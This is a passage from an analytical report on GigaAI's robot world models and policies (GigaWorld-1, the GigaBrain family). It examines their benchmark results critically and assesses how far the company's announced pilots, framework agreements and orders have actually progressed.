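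| CogVideoX | 5 billion | 0.678 | 0.644 | 0.161 | 0.562 |
| SVD | 1.5 billion | 0.650 | 0.645 | 0.093 | 0.557 |
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 0.686 | 0.600 | 0.158 | 0.536 |

The paper's headline figure of 14.9% is GigaWorld-1's improvement over Wan 2.2. Its lead over Cosmos-Predict2.5, the strongest rival, is 11.6%. All of that lead comes from similarity to the real video and the path of the arm, and GigaWorld-1's individual frames look slightly worse than Cosmos's.

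Part of GigaWorld-1's lead reflects extra information about the robot's movements. Wan 2.1's scores here match those of the version that received no robot movements in the earlier experiment, and without them a model can hardly draw the arm in the right place. Most of the other rivals are also ordinary video generators that work from text and images, so they probably lacked this information too. The lead is still a reason to choose GigaWorld-1 for testing policies, but it is weak evidence that GigaAI is better than Nvidia or Alibaba at modelling physics.

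### Testing a policy without a robot

Real tests are slow. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials.

A test in GigaWorld-1 starts with the first camera images from a real trial whose outcome is known. The policy and the world model then alternate until the task ends, and a person or a vision-language model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

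For such a test to be useful, policies that do well in the model should also do well in reality. Ma and colleagues express this as

ρ = Corr(S_real, S_wm),

where S_real is a policy's success rate on the real robot and S_wm is its success rate in the world model. If ρ is close to 1, the world model puts policies in nearly the right order. They call this agreement their central quantity, but they give no value of ρ for GigaWorld-1.

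The GigaWorld-1 paper plots real success rates against generated ones for four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring out fries. GigaWorld-1 comes closer to the real rates than three models that outside teams had entered in a GigaAI competition. Two of those three predicted successes that did not happen on the robot. The plots are evidence that generated and real results agree, but mostly about which tasks are hard. An engineer who uses the model wants to know which of two policies is better at the same task, and a model could rank tasks correctly but still rank the policies wrongly.

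mcobzarenco (2026), in *GigaWorld-1 / WMBench*, a set of personal reading notes, makes a similar complaint: the paper's 324,000 "rollouts" are graded videos, and it never tests the ranking of policies on real robots. The number is indeed misleading. The 324,000 items are short segments, and it takes 20 to 30 of them to make one complete attempt at a task, so they amount to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. They also come from models entered in the competition by more than 100 teams, not from GigaWorld-1 alone.

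Those graded attempts are still useful because they show which measures of video quality predict a correct outcome. People scored each attempt from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 meaning the model correctly predicted whether the robot would succeed. The best predictor was whether objects kept their appearance from frame to frame, with a correlation of 0.88. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45. A model can keep the background perfectly stable by generating a frozen picture in which the robot never moves, which is useless for testing.

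The automated score for realistic contact between robot and object also had a slightly negative correlation, −0.11. Ma and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models can't judge physical realism well enough for this purpose. That casts doubt on the filter in GigaWorld-0, which uses a similar judge. Vision-language models are better at the simpler task of judging how an attempt turned out. One that GigaAI trained on human ratings gave the same 0–3 score as people did for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

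### The evidence from other benchmarks

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) compared 14 world models on the visual quality of their videos and on the models' usefulness to robots. It found a large gap between the two, and high visual quality often did not lead to success at the tasks. The follow-up, *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li et al., 2026), extended several video models to predict touch as well as images, then used them to control a simulated robot. Wan 2.2 had the most accurate touch predictions and plugged in an HDMI cable in every trial, but it never lifted a bottle, which a simpler policy without a world model did in 80% of trials. Another model, Genie Envisioner, did better than a third, Vidar, on one of two measures of prediction quality, but it failed every cable trial, while Vidar succeeded in 70%.

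Jin and colleagues also found evidence in favour of world models. When they gave the part of the system that chooses movements the true future images, it succeeded at adjusting a bottle 66% of the time, compared with 32% without any future images. This suggests that sufficiently accurate predictions would help a lot. Training policies inside world models also improved their results in simulation. On real robots, however, they found severe gaps, particularly in tasks with prolonged contact, such as wiping a table.

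The best evidence that a world model can rank policies comes from outside GigaAI. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, researchers ran eight policies through 4,188 rollouts in a video model. The results had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. Eight policies is a small sample, and the correlation would be just as high if the model overrated every policy by 20 percentage points. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that generated video is too unreliable for testing. Compounding errors evidently don't have to ruin a comparison, provided they affect all the policies about equally. (The researchers call their system WorldArena too, but it is unrelated to the benchmark by Shang and colleagues.)

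GigaAI's best-known result is on Shang and colleagues' benchmark. On March 30, 2026, *Securities Times* reported that GigaWorld-1 had taken first place, was the only robot world model with an overall score above 60, and was 16% ahead of the runner-up in "physics adherence". The overall score is presumably EWMScore, the benchmark's main score, which averages 16 measures of video quality on a 0-to-100 scale. EWMScore leaves out the tests of usefulness to robots, where Shang and colleagues found the gap.

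GigaAI's own later research also weakens this result. Ma and colleagues found that three of the 16 measures are negatively correlated with correct outcomes. One of these, the score for realistic contact, makes up half of "physics adherence", though the other half, the path of the arm, is more meaningful. The March entry also predates the public release by more than three months, so it may be a different version of the model.

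In June WoW, a rival from Beijing, came first in the part of the WorldArena Challenge that measures whether generated data improves robot policies, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard*. GigaAI built GigaWorld-0 to generate data for this purpose. GigaWorld-1's lead in testing policies is based on GigaAI's own benchmark, which uses tasks recorded on the company's own robots. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's newer Cosmos 3 because Nvidia had not yet released the version that handles several cameras.

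## GigaAI's models that control robots: GigaBrain

GigaBrain is GigaAI's family of robot policies. GigaAI uses world models to make training data for these policies and to give them predictions as input. A related model, GigaWorld-Policy, learns by predicting video. GigaAI's papers report large gains from these methods, but mostly on tasks the company chose, and many of the figures come from only 10 to 50 trials.

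### GigaBrain-0 and synthetic data

*GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) describes a VLA for two-armed robots on wheels. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, and can also use depth (the distance to each point in the image). It outputs a short sequence of arm and gripper movements, which the robot carries out before the model processes new images.

GigaBrain-0 combines two networks. PaliGemma2, a vision-language model from Google, interprets the images and the instruction. The second network turns that interpretation into movements by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in DriveDreamer. In training, engineers mix a recorded sequence of movements, a, with random noise, ε:

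τa + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movements). The network learns the difference between a and ε, which gives the direction from the noise to the recording. To control a robot, it follows that direction from pure noise in small steps.

The vision-language part also learns to write the next subgoal, such as "pick up the bowl", and to mark ten points along the gripper's path across the image. Ye and colleagues added these outputs to help with long tasks. They also prevented movement errors from changing the vision-language part during training, so that learning to move would not damage its ability to interpret instructions.

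The real training data came from three public datasets and 1,182 hours of GigaAI's own recordings. GigaWorld supplied the synthetic data.

In three experiments, the researchers varied the probability that each training example was synthetic. Each time, they took 50 real demonstrations of one narrow situation, added synthetic versions of other situations, and tested the policy on a real robot.

| What varied in the test | Task | Real demonstrations | Trials | Success rate with synthetic data |
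|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture | Folding clothes | White clothes only | 50 (10 garments) | Above 80% at shares of 75% and 90% |
| Position of objects | Clearing a table | One arrangement | 50 (10 arrangements) | Above 90% at a share of 75% |
| Camera position | Clearing a table | One camera position | 45 (9 positions) | Above 80% at a share of 90% |

Without synthetic data, the policy did badly when the test differed from the demonstrations. In the folding test, its success rate reached nearly 70% when synthetic data made up 50% of the training mix, and passed 80% with a larger share. The second gain is only about five more successes in 50 trials, which could be luck. Longer training doesn't explain the gains, because every version trained for 20,000 steps.

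The set-up favours synthetic data, though. The demonstrations used only white clothes, and adding a few coloured shirts might also have helped. In the test of object positions, a physics simulator supplied the new arrangements and GigaWorld made the pictures look realistic. Ye and colleagues did not try simpler alternatives, such as recolouring the recorded images or training on the simulator's own pictures. The experiments show that varied training data helps and that GigaWorld can supply it, but they don't show that a world model is the best source.

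GigaBrain-0 also beat π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, on all six tasks that Ye and colleagues tried. It led by 30 percentage points at folding clothes and by 10 points each at preparing paper towels, moving boxes and moving laundry baskets. Both models trained on the same demonstrations of each task. But π0 was a year old and had a successor, π0.5. GigaBrain-0 also differs from π0 in more than its synthetic data, so that data may not explain the whole lead. A smaller version, GigaBrain-0-Small, matched π0's 80% success rate at clearing a table and ran ten times faster on a robot's onboard computer.

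### GigaBrain-0.5M*: learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a four-step form of reinforcement learning called RAMP.

1. Engineers train a world model on 4,000 hours of real robot recordings. It predicts the camera images 12, 24, 36 and 48 time steps ahead. It also predicts a value, which is minus the number of steps left until the task is complete. If the robot needs 40 more steps to put a cup in the sink, the value is −40. If it is likely to fail, the value is much lower.
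2. They train the policy with two extra inputs, the predicted future in compressed form and a flag that marks whether the recorded movements went better than expected.
3. The robot attempts the task, and a person takes over when it gets into trouble. The engineers keep both the robot's movements and the corrections.
4. They retrain the world model and the policy on the new recordings, mixing in older data for the world model, and then return to step 3.

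The flag depends on the advantage, A. Each step costs 1, so without discounting the advantage over n steps is

A = −n + v(after) − v(before),

where v is the predicted value. Suppose the robot is 40 steps from success and, ten steps later, only 25 steps away. Then A = −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, and the flag is 1 if the threshold is zero. If the robot is still 35 steps away, A = −5 and the flag is 0. When the finished policy controls a robot, engineers always set the flag to 1, which steers it towards the movements that went better than expected.

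The policy practises only on real robots, never inside the world model. Engineers hide the world model's predictions in 20% of training examples so that the policy can run without them when speed matters.

Wang and colleagues compared RAMP with two other methods, AWR and RECAP, applying all three to the same base model, GigaBrain-0.5. AWR imitates the robot's own recordings and gives more weight to the better ones. Physical Intelligence's RECAP supplies the flag but no predicted future. RAMP came close to 100% on all three tasks (packing boxes, making espresso and folding laundry) and clearly beat both methods. Its lead over RECAP was about 30 points on boxes and espresso. The paper's abstract claims a similar gain for laundry, but the discussion of results highlights only the other two tasks.

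The comparison with RECAP is informative because the predicted future is the main difference between the two methods. Wang and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran. A lead of 30 points would be convincing after 50 trials per method but could be luck after ten.

They also trained policies on identical demonstrations with and without the world model's input, before any robot had practised. The input helped on all four tasks, by up to about 30 points on box packing when a single policy learned all four, so the gain is unlikely to come only from the extra recordings in steps 3 and 4. However, the world model had learned from 4,000 hours of recordings and a video generator's earlier training, so the policy still benefited indirectly from that data.

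The world model was only slightly better than an ordinary vision-language model at judging progress. On about a million video frames, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.802 with the correct values, compared with 0.797 for the vision-language model. The correlation was 0.729 for a world model that predicted only values, not images.

### GigaWorld-Policy: predicting video only in training

Like Fast-WAM, GigaWorld-Policy (March 2026) can skip the video prediction when it acts. Motus, a rival policy that generates video as the robot works, takes 3.2 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to compute the robot's next movements.

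During training, the network processes the current images, the robot's joint positions, the next 48 movements and four future video frames as one sequence. A mask makes the network predict the movements from the current images and joint positions without seeing the future frames, but lets it use the movements as well when it predicts those frames. Predicting the frames teaches the network what the movements do. Engineers can leave out the future frames at run time because the movements never depended on them.

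GigaAI tested the policy 20 times on each of four real tasks: clearing a desk, scanning a QR code, sweeping up rubbish and stacking bowls.

| Policy | Time to choose movements | Average score on real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy | 360 ms | 83% |
| Motus | 3,231 ms | 76% |
| π0.5 | 225 ms | 69% |
| GigaBrain-0 | 452 ms | 68% |
| Cosmos-Policy (Nvidia) | 1,413 ms | 58% |

GigaWorld-Policy is nine times faster than Motus, though slower than π0.5. Its 7-point lead in the score is less certain, because over 80 trials that is about six successes. The scoring was also generous, since the robot had up to five attempts per trial and could earn half a point for picking up an object without placing it correctly.

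Two further experiments help show whether the gain comes from the world model or from more data. When GigaAI removed the future frames from training, the score fell from 83% to 60%. When it kept the frames but removed about 10,000 hours of preliminary training on video of robots and people, the score fell to 57%. Both matter, but their effects are hard to separate because one of the main benefits of a world model is that it can use more data. An ordinary VLA can't learn directly from video of people at work, which usually has no robot movements to imitate, but a model that predicts video can.

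GigaWorld-Policy also needed fewer demonstrations. With five per task it scored 69%, the same as π0.5 with 50.

The successor described in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (July 2026) starts from GigaWorld-1, the company's scene generator, which now contributes directly to a policy. It handles video and movements in separate parts of the network, which reduces the computation needed to act. Its time of 85 milliseconds, down from 360, was measured on a different chip, an RTX 4090, so some of the improvement may come from the chip rather than the design.

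### GigaBrain-0.7: more real data and a separate world model

GigaBrain-0.7 has three parts. One plans the next subtask, another chooses movements, and the third, a world model based on GigaWorld-1, predicts what the scene should look like when the robot has made progress. The world model also estimates progress, and that estimate becomes a flag like the one in RAMP. In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these two outputs separately on real robots.

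| Input from the world model | Gift wrapping | Cube sorting | Clothes folding | Time to fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | 100% | 107 s |
| Predicted image | 20% | 50% | 100% | 83 s |
| Progress flag | 60% | 45% | 100% | 79 s |
| Both | 80% | 55% | 100% | 75 s |

Most of the large gain on gift wrapping comes from the flag. The flag is always positive when the robot acts, so it helps by separating good and bad movements in the training data. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary vision-language model could estimate progress almost as well. The predicted image, which does require a world model, added 10 to 20 points. Ye and colleagues typically ran 10 to 20 trials per result. With 20 trials, the rise in cube sorting from 40% to 55% would be three more successes.

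GigaAI has also shifted its training data toward recordings from real robots. GigaBrain-0.5 trained on just over 10,000 hours of data, of which more than 6,000 were synthetic, though the introduction to the GigaBrain-0.5M* paper calls all of it "real-world". GigaBrain-0.7 trained on 37,257 hours, and world models generated only 4,153 of them, or 11%. Recordings from real robots rose from about 4,000 hours to 20,536, although GigaAI had presented GigaBrain-0 as a way to rely less on them. Ye and colleagues found that more robot recordings and more human demonstrations both improved GigaBrain-0.7, but they did not test how much the synthetic hours contributed.

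They also compared GigaBrain-0.7 with rivals after training each model on demonstrations of the test tasks. On five complex tasks with the PiPER, a widely used robot arm, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.9% and π0.5 averaged 76.6%. On seven tasks with GigaAI's own humanoid, the Maker H01, the averages were 74.1% and 45.2%. The PiPER comparison is fairer, because the Maker H01 had supplied 44% of the real-robot video frames in GigaBrain-0.7's earlier training, and π0.5 had presumably never trained on that robot before.

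GigaBrain-0.7's best results come from practice with human corrections. On four tasks, including installing a bearing and fastening a cable tie, the average success rate rose from 30% after demonstrations to 57.5% after training on recorded attempts, and to 100% after further practice on the robot. If each 100% comes from ten trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, so a factory would need a much longer test.

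### GigaBrain-WBC-0.5: controlling a humanoid's whole body

A humanoid also has to keep its balance. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that makes a humanoid copy a human operator's movements or follow movements chosen by another program. The controller sets targets for 29 joints 50 times a second and uses no cameras.

At each step, the controller predicts the robot's next movement, the next state of its body and the range of commands likely to come next. It is therefore mainly a world model of the robot's own body, although contact with a chair or a step affects its predictions. If the actual command falls far outside the predicted range, the controller limits it to the edge of that range. For example, a robot told to sit where there is no chair settles into a stable pose instead of falling.

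To train it, GigaAI needed recordings of people on stairs, chairs and platforms, and the shapes of those objects. Its software searched 2,188 hours of motion-capture recordings for moments when part of the body stopped abruptly against something, and placed a surface there. This produced about 73 hours of movement on terrain.

All the success rates are from simulation, and each test used 136 or 150 recorded movements. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with three other general controllers, including Nvidia's SONIC. The last two columns show the results with parts of their method removed.

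| Simulated test | Full controller | Best rival | Without terrain data | Without world model and robustness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 96.3% | 94.1% | 97.8% | 80.1% |
| Terrain | 81.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 76.7% |
| Physically implausible commands | 83.1% | 70.6% | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Recovery from falls | 99.3% | 5.9% | 100.0% | 9.6% |

The controller's success rate on terrain is 4.3 times that of the best rival, but little of that lead comes from the world model. Without the world model and the robustness training, the controller still succeeded 76.7% of the time, while without the terrain data it did worse than every rival. The rivals had trained on flat ground. The test movements came from one of the collections used in training, though from different recordings, and GigaAI's software had added the surfaces.

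The figure for falls has a similar problem, because the version without the world model had also never practised starting from the ground, which may account for most of the difference. The world model probably does help the robot follow commands accurately, since the average error on flat ground was 77 mm with the world model and robustness training and 130 mm without either.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated GigaAI's controller on real robots but reported no success rates, so the demonstrations don't show how often it works outside simulation. They sent the same live commands to two Unitree G1 humanoids, one running SONIC and the other GigaAI's controller. GigaAI's robot sat on a box, stepped onto a platform and lifted a fire extinguisher. The SONIC robot only half-squatted, failed to use the platform and fell over with the extinguisher. GigaAI's robot also got up after being kicked over.

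### Rankings on independent tests

RoboChallenge is the most useful outside test because it runs policies through 30 standard tasks on 20 real robots that GigaAI doesn't control. Wang and colleagues report that an intermediate version, GigaBrain-0.1, ranked first on February 9, 2026, with a success rate of 51.67%, ahead of π0.5 at 42.67%.

In June, Zhidongxi reported that GigaBrain-0 was first with 67%, nearly 10 points ahead of π0.5. This would put π0.5 at about 57%, which doesn't match the February figures. The article may have used a score that gives partial credit, or both policies may have improved. The GigaBrain-0.7 paper, published in August, gives no RoboChallenge result, so GigaAI's current rank there is unclear.

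GigaAI's own tests also produced a different ranking from the one in February. In August, Ye and colleagues compared GigaBrain-0.1 with π0.5 on two groups of tasks and two robots, and π0.5 had the higher average in all four comparisons. Rankings evidently depend heavily on which tasks are chosen.

GigaBrain-0.7's other public rankings are from simulation. On August 15, 2026, its scores compared with those of π0.5 as follows:

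| Benchmark | GigaBrain-0.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 66.8% | 70.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 67.9% | 46.0% |
| EBench | 33.3% | 28.1% |
| RoboColiseum, following instructions | 0.817 | 0.746 |
| RoboColiseum, spatial reasoning | 0.473 | 0.356 |
| RoboColiseum, robustness | 0.680 | 0.613 |
| RoboColiseum, general manipulation | 0.609 | 0.582 |

GigaBrain-0.7 ranked first on RoboColiseum for instructions, spatial reasoning and robustness, although on instructions it led the next entry, Z0-AE, by less than half a point out of 100. On EBench, GigaAI claims first place only among publicly available models. Its comparison omits Qwen-RobotManip, an Alibaba model on the full leaderboard.

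The RoboTwin result needs more caution. For the final stage of training, the rules allow 50 demonstrations per task, all in clean scenes, but GigaBrain-0.7's earlier training data included recordings from RoboTwin and EBench. If the RoboTwin recordings covered randomised scenes, they could explain why the policy did no worse in those scenes than in clean ones, while π0.5 lost almost 25 points.

The same leaderboard casts doubt on an earlier comparison. In the GigaWorld-Policy paper, that policy averaged about 86% on RoboTwin and π0.5 about 44%, after both had trained on 27,500 demonstrations. But on the leaderboard, π0.5 scored 70.7% in clean scenes after training on just 2,500. π0.5 was probably poorly tuned in GigaAI's comparison, which would account for much of the 42-point gap. Motus, the stronger rival in that comparison, scored about 88%, slightly more than GigaWorld-Policy.

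## What GigaAI has sold: pilots, agreements, orders and revenue

GigaAI has announced a factory project, an order for home robots and a plan to put 1,000 robots to work in Wuxi, a manufacturing city near Shanghai. It has not published any revenue figures. Most of its named deals are pilots or framework agreements, which may never lead to sales. GigaAI may earn more from software for testing automated driving, but it has not named the customers or disclosed amounts for that business.

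### Five stages of demand

Robot companies use words like "deployment" and "partnership" for very different levels of commitment. Suppose a warehouse wants robots to unload boxes.

| Stage | What happens | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few robots work at the warehouse on trial, paid or unpaid | Whether the warehouse wants more |
| Framework agreement | The companies agree on a goal, such as 100 robots in three years | Whether anyone has to buy them |
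| Order | The warehouse commits to buying a stated number at a stated price | Whether the supplier can deliver |
| Delivery | The robots arrive | Whether they work well enough for the warehouse to accept them |
| Recognised revenue | The supplier has earned the money under accounting rules and records it as income | Whether the sale made a profit and the warehouse will buy again |

Companies sometimes sign a framework agreement before any pilot, and such an agreement can bring in no orders or revenue even when it involves well-known companies. For example, Robotech, a listed Chinese equipment maker, told investors in its *Announcement on Matters Concerning Cooperation* that its subsidiary's work with Nvidia had produced no orders or revenue so far.

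Even firm orders can be far larger than revenue. Geek+, a maker of warehouse robots listed in Hong Kong, signed new orders worth 2.385 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 but had revenue of 1.284 billion, according to DoNews' *极智嘉2026上半年业绩发布* (2026), an automated summary of the company's results. That gap is normal for a growing company, because orders signed in June may not become revenue until the next year. Subscription orders take even longer to become revenue, since the supplier earns the money month by month.

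### What GigaAI sells

GigaAI makes two families of robots. Shiguang is for homes, and its first model, the S1, has arms on a wheeled base. Maker is mainly for factories. GigaAI tested the Maker H01 in its papers. In August 2026 it launched a two-legged model, the Maker L01, according to *Hong Kong Commercial Daily*'s *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026).

The company also makes equipment for recording training data. According to Zhidongxi, the range includes a low-cost robot called the Maker M01, a handheld device and a device for first-person recording. GigaAI uses this equipment itself and expected to have a million hours of recordings by the end of 2026. It is unclear how much of the equipment GigaAI sells to others.

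GigaAI's third business is supplying its models as software, through an online interface or under licence. Customers can be robot makers, industrial companies or automated-driving developers. For driving, it offers a simulator based on DriveDreamer.

The simulator may be GigaAI's most mature product. Zhidongxi reported in June that it had more than 30 clients among carmakers and automated-driving companies in China and abroad, and mentioned signed supplier nominations and mass-production work. A nomination means a carmaker has chosen a supplier for a particular project, so it is much closer to an order than a framework agreement is. But Zhidongxi named no clients and gave no contract values.

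Gasgoo also says GigaAI has "hundreds of leading clients" across robotics, driving and content creation. Some may have spent very little, and it is unclear whether GigaAI counts users of its free models as clients.

### How far each deal has got

The table gives the furthest stage that the public evidence supports for each deal.

| Deal | Made public | Furthest stage | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
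| FAW Mould factory | April 2026 | Pilot | Number of robots, speed, reliability, price |
| 1,000 robots with Longsheng | June 2026 | Framework agreement, with a first batch delivered | Buyers, price, size of the batch |
| About 100 home robots | By June 2026 | Order, according to GigaAI | Buyer, price, deliveries |
| Driving simulator | By June 2026 | Orders, according to GigaAI | Clients, contract values |
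| JD.com and EMS | By July 2026 | Unclear | What they bought, if anything |
| CR Mixc | September 2026 | Framework agreement | Sites, number of robots, price |
| Robam | November 2026 | Framework agreement | Number of robots, price |

### The FAW Mould factory

In April 2026 GigaAI and Alibaba Cloud brought the Maker H01 robot into a factory of FAW Mould, which makes tooling for car bodies and belongs to the state-owned carmaker FAW Group. GigaBrain controlled the robot, and GigaWorld served as the world model. The robot's tasks included taking boxes off a stack and carrying them to another area while avoiding moving obstacles. GigaAI called this the first complete solution of its kind in a real Chinese factory.

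The only performance figure Zhidongxi gives is the robot's setup time, which was weeks instead of the several months that conventional automation needs. Faster setup would help a factory that often changes its products, but a factory manager would also want to know how many boxes the robot moves per hour, how often a worker has to step in and whether the robot can run for a whole shift.

Some rivals publish more than GigaAI does. *三年赋能1万个工业现场，深圳这家企业让机器人如蜂群般工作* (Yan, 2026) describes a robot from the Shenzhen company Youibot that needs as few as 50 recordings at a new site to reach a 90% success rate. This is also a company's claim, and a 10% failure rate would be unacceptable in most factories, but a customer can check the figure.

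A successful pilot can lead to a purchase within weeks. In July 2025 the Shanghai company AgiBot livestreamed its robots doing factory work for three hours without a break. Fulin, a car-parts maker, then bought robots in a deal worth tens of millions of yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Neither GigaAI nor FAW Mould has announced a follow-up order since their project in April. FAW may have placed one privately, but GigaAI publicises steps much smaller than an order.

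### The plan for 1,000 robots in Wuxi

The Wuxi plan is GigaAI's largest announced deal. According to Gasgoo's *Deployment of 1,000 Units in 3 Years, GigaAI Signs Another Major Partnership*, GigaAI and Longsheng Weirui, a subsidiary of the listed car-parts maker Longsheng Technology, "aim to facilitate" the deployment of 1,000 robots at public institutions and other companies in Wuxi within three years. These terms are much weaker than the description in Zhidongxi's article, which calls the deal the world's first industrial deployment of general-purpose robots at thousand-unit scale and the end of small trials in China.

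Longsheng Weirui will build the robot bodies and GigaAI will supply the models that control them. Longsheng is therefore mainly a supplier in this plan, though it may use some of the robots itself. The companies have not named most of the buyers and may not have found them yet.

Gasgoo adds that a first batch has passed industrial handling tests and that the partners have delivered it, but doesn't give the batch's size or recipient. Since Longsheng Weirui makes the bodies, it may have delivered them to GigaAI, which would make GigaAI the customer.

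Longsheng's filings give little evidence that the plan is a large order. Longsheng Technology's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), says that its robot business was still small and had made no notable contribution to results. The report's review of that business names Bosch and the steelmaker Baosteel as industrial partners, and LingBot-VLA, from a company in the Ant group, as the robot's control model. It does not mention GigaAI, although Longsheng published the report more than two months after the announcement.

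Longsheng is also developing its own humanoid, Lansen, which already picks up motor parts in the company's plant. CNFOL's *当具身智能的大脑遇上身体* (2026) reported that Longsheng Weirui signed another framework agreement in October, this time with Gewu Zhitong, a Hangzhou company that also develops robot-control software. GigaAI is one of several partners, and Longsheng could fill a Wuxi customer's order with a model other than GigaAI's.

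Wuxi Longsheng Technology's *Announcement on Receiving Project Designation Letter from Customer by Wholly-Owned Subsidiary* describes a firmer deal, for electric-motor parts for United Automotive Electronic Systems. It names the customer and the parts, estimates revenue of 2 billion yuan over three years and gives a start date for production. Longsheng appears to have filed no such notice about GigaAI. A binding contract could still exist, because exchanges require separate notices only for contracts that are large relative to the company.

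A similar plan gives a rough idea of what 1,000 robots might be worth. In September 2025 the display maker HKC planned to deploy more than 1,000 robots from AI² Robotics in its factories over three years. GMT8 Press' *Strategic agreements and intention orders are continuous* (2025) put the total at nearly 500 million yuan, or about 500,000 yuan per robot. At that price, the Wuxi plan would bring in around 170 million yuan a year if the partners reached their target at an even pace over three years, and GigaAI would have to share this revenue with Longsheng. Prices may well have fallen since then.

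Other companies have announced firmer commitments. Gasgoo's *EngineAI Duolun Technology join forces to deploy over 2000 humanoid robots* reports that Duolun plans to buy at least 2,000 robots from EngineAI over three years, depending on progress and market demand. In Wuxi, a subsidiary of PIA Automation reported orders in hand for 1,000 robots, according to *Securities Times*' *均普智能无锡子公司首批G2机器人正式下线 在手订单已达1000台*. GigaAI and Longsheng have not announced an order book or a buyer with a minimum purchase.

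### Home robots, JD.com and EMS

By June, GigaAI had won what Zhidongxi describes as China's first order for a hundred robots to work in real homes. GigaAI planned to start operating the robot, the Shiguang S1, at scale between July and September. Zhidongxi doesn't name the buyer or give the price. The order may combine purchases by a hundred families, which would be better evidence of a consumer market, or it may come from one company planning to run a home-help service, which would be more likely to reorder in bulk.

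There is no public evidence that the robots have arrived. On September 16, near the end of the planned period, Gasgoo's *D-Robotics and GiGAAI Enter Strategic Partnership* (2026) described GigaBrain as still "advancing toward commercial deployment" in homes and factories. Under that partnership, D-Robotics supplies the computing hardware on which GigaAI's models will run, so it is not a sale by GigaAI.

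There is less evidence about the online retailer JD.com and the postal courier EMS. Zhou's July report lists both as customers but gives no product, quantity or date. Both companies run large warehouses, so they could use robots that sort or carry parcels. JD.com may also want equipment for collecting data. A September headline on Gasgoo's site reported that another company, Maniformer, had delivered its 20,000th MEgo device to JD.com. The device's name suggests that it is a first-person recorder. If JD.com buys similar devices from GigaAI, those sales are real but don't show that GigaAI's robots can do warehouse work.

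### CR Mixc and Robam

CR Mixc Lifestyle, part of the state-owned China Resources group, manages housing, offices and shopping centres. Its September agreement with GigaAI covers cleaning, delivery, reception, security and equipment inspection. According to Gasgoo's *GigaAI and CR Mixc Forge Partnership* (2026), the companies have yet to choose the buildings for the first pilots. The agreement could become valuable, because a robot that works in one managed building could work in many others, but CR Mixc has not publicly committed to buying any robots.

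GigaAI's November agreement with Robam, a kitchen appliance maker, is at an even earlier stage. Gasgoo's *GigaAI and Robam Appliances Sign Strategic Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the two companies will begin by assessing whether they can collect data and train models for cooking. They hope to develop products together later.

Both agreements give GigaAI access to places where its robots can practise and record data. This access is valuable because the company is short of robot recordings, but it may cost GigaAI money rather than bring in revenue, and the announcements don't specify who pays.

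### Is China an unusually good market?

At the July conference, Huang argued that China was well placed to apply AI in the physical world, and the practical case for this is strong. Yan's article on Youibot says the company can test new designs faster because it can get circuit boards, sensors and mechanical parts made near its Shenzhen base. Local factories also bring their production problems directly to its engineers. GigaAI has similar advantages because it can practise in FAW Mould's factory and have Longsheng build robot bodies.

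Chinese companies are also delivering robots in large numbers. AgiBot delivered its 20,000th robot in September 2026 to the theme-park operator Chimelong, which is taking more than 300 in the first phase, according to Leiphone's *智元第20000台具身机器人交付长隆，首期超300台机器人常驻乐园*. AgiBot's executives had told China Daily that 2026 would be the year the industry moved from proving its technology to large-scale commercial use (*Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026).

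It is unclear whether customers are buying robots because the robots do useful work at a reasonable price. Some buy them for research or to collect training data, and those purchases may stop when a project's budget runs out. Other customers are part of the robot industry. Zhidongxi's *成立11个月，这家具身智能创企把100台机器人送进产线* (2026) reports on Zhijian Dongli, a startup that had delivered its first 100 robots by July. The company told reporters that the largest share went to industrial customers connected with robot components, and the rest to electronics production lines, researchers and software developers. The component makers have work for the robots, such as loading machine tools, but they also benefit when robot makers grow, so they have a reason to buy early.

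Government support makes demand harder to judge. Gasgoo's *Largest Batch of Robots in Central China Delivered in Optics Valley* describes the delivery of nearly 100 inspection robots in August 2026 for security patrols in cities including Wuhan, Shanghai and Wuxi. The first 30 are four-legged and cost over 100,000 yuan each. Wuxi's local government also has an interest in Longsheng's success. Zhitong Caijing reported that Longsheng had agreed with Wuxi's Binhu district to build a robot centre for about 350 million yuan. Public institutions in Wuxi are among the intended users of GigaAI's 1,000 robots.

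Many of GigaAI's deals are with state-linked organisations. FAW Mould, EMS and CR Mixc all belong to state-owned groups, while JD.com and Robam are private. State-owned companies make up a large part of Chinese industry, and they can have a real need for robots, as FAW Mould does for moving boxes. But they may also run a pilot because national policy favours robots, even if the robot costs more than the worker it replaces.

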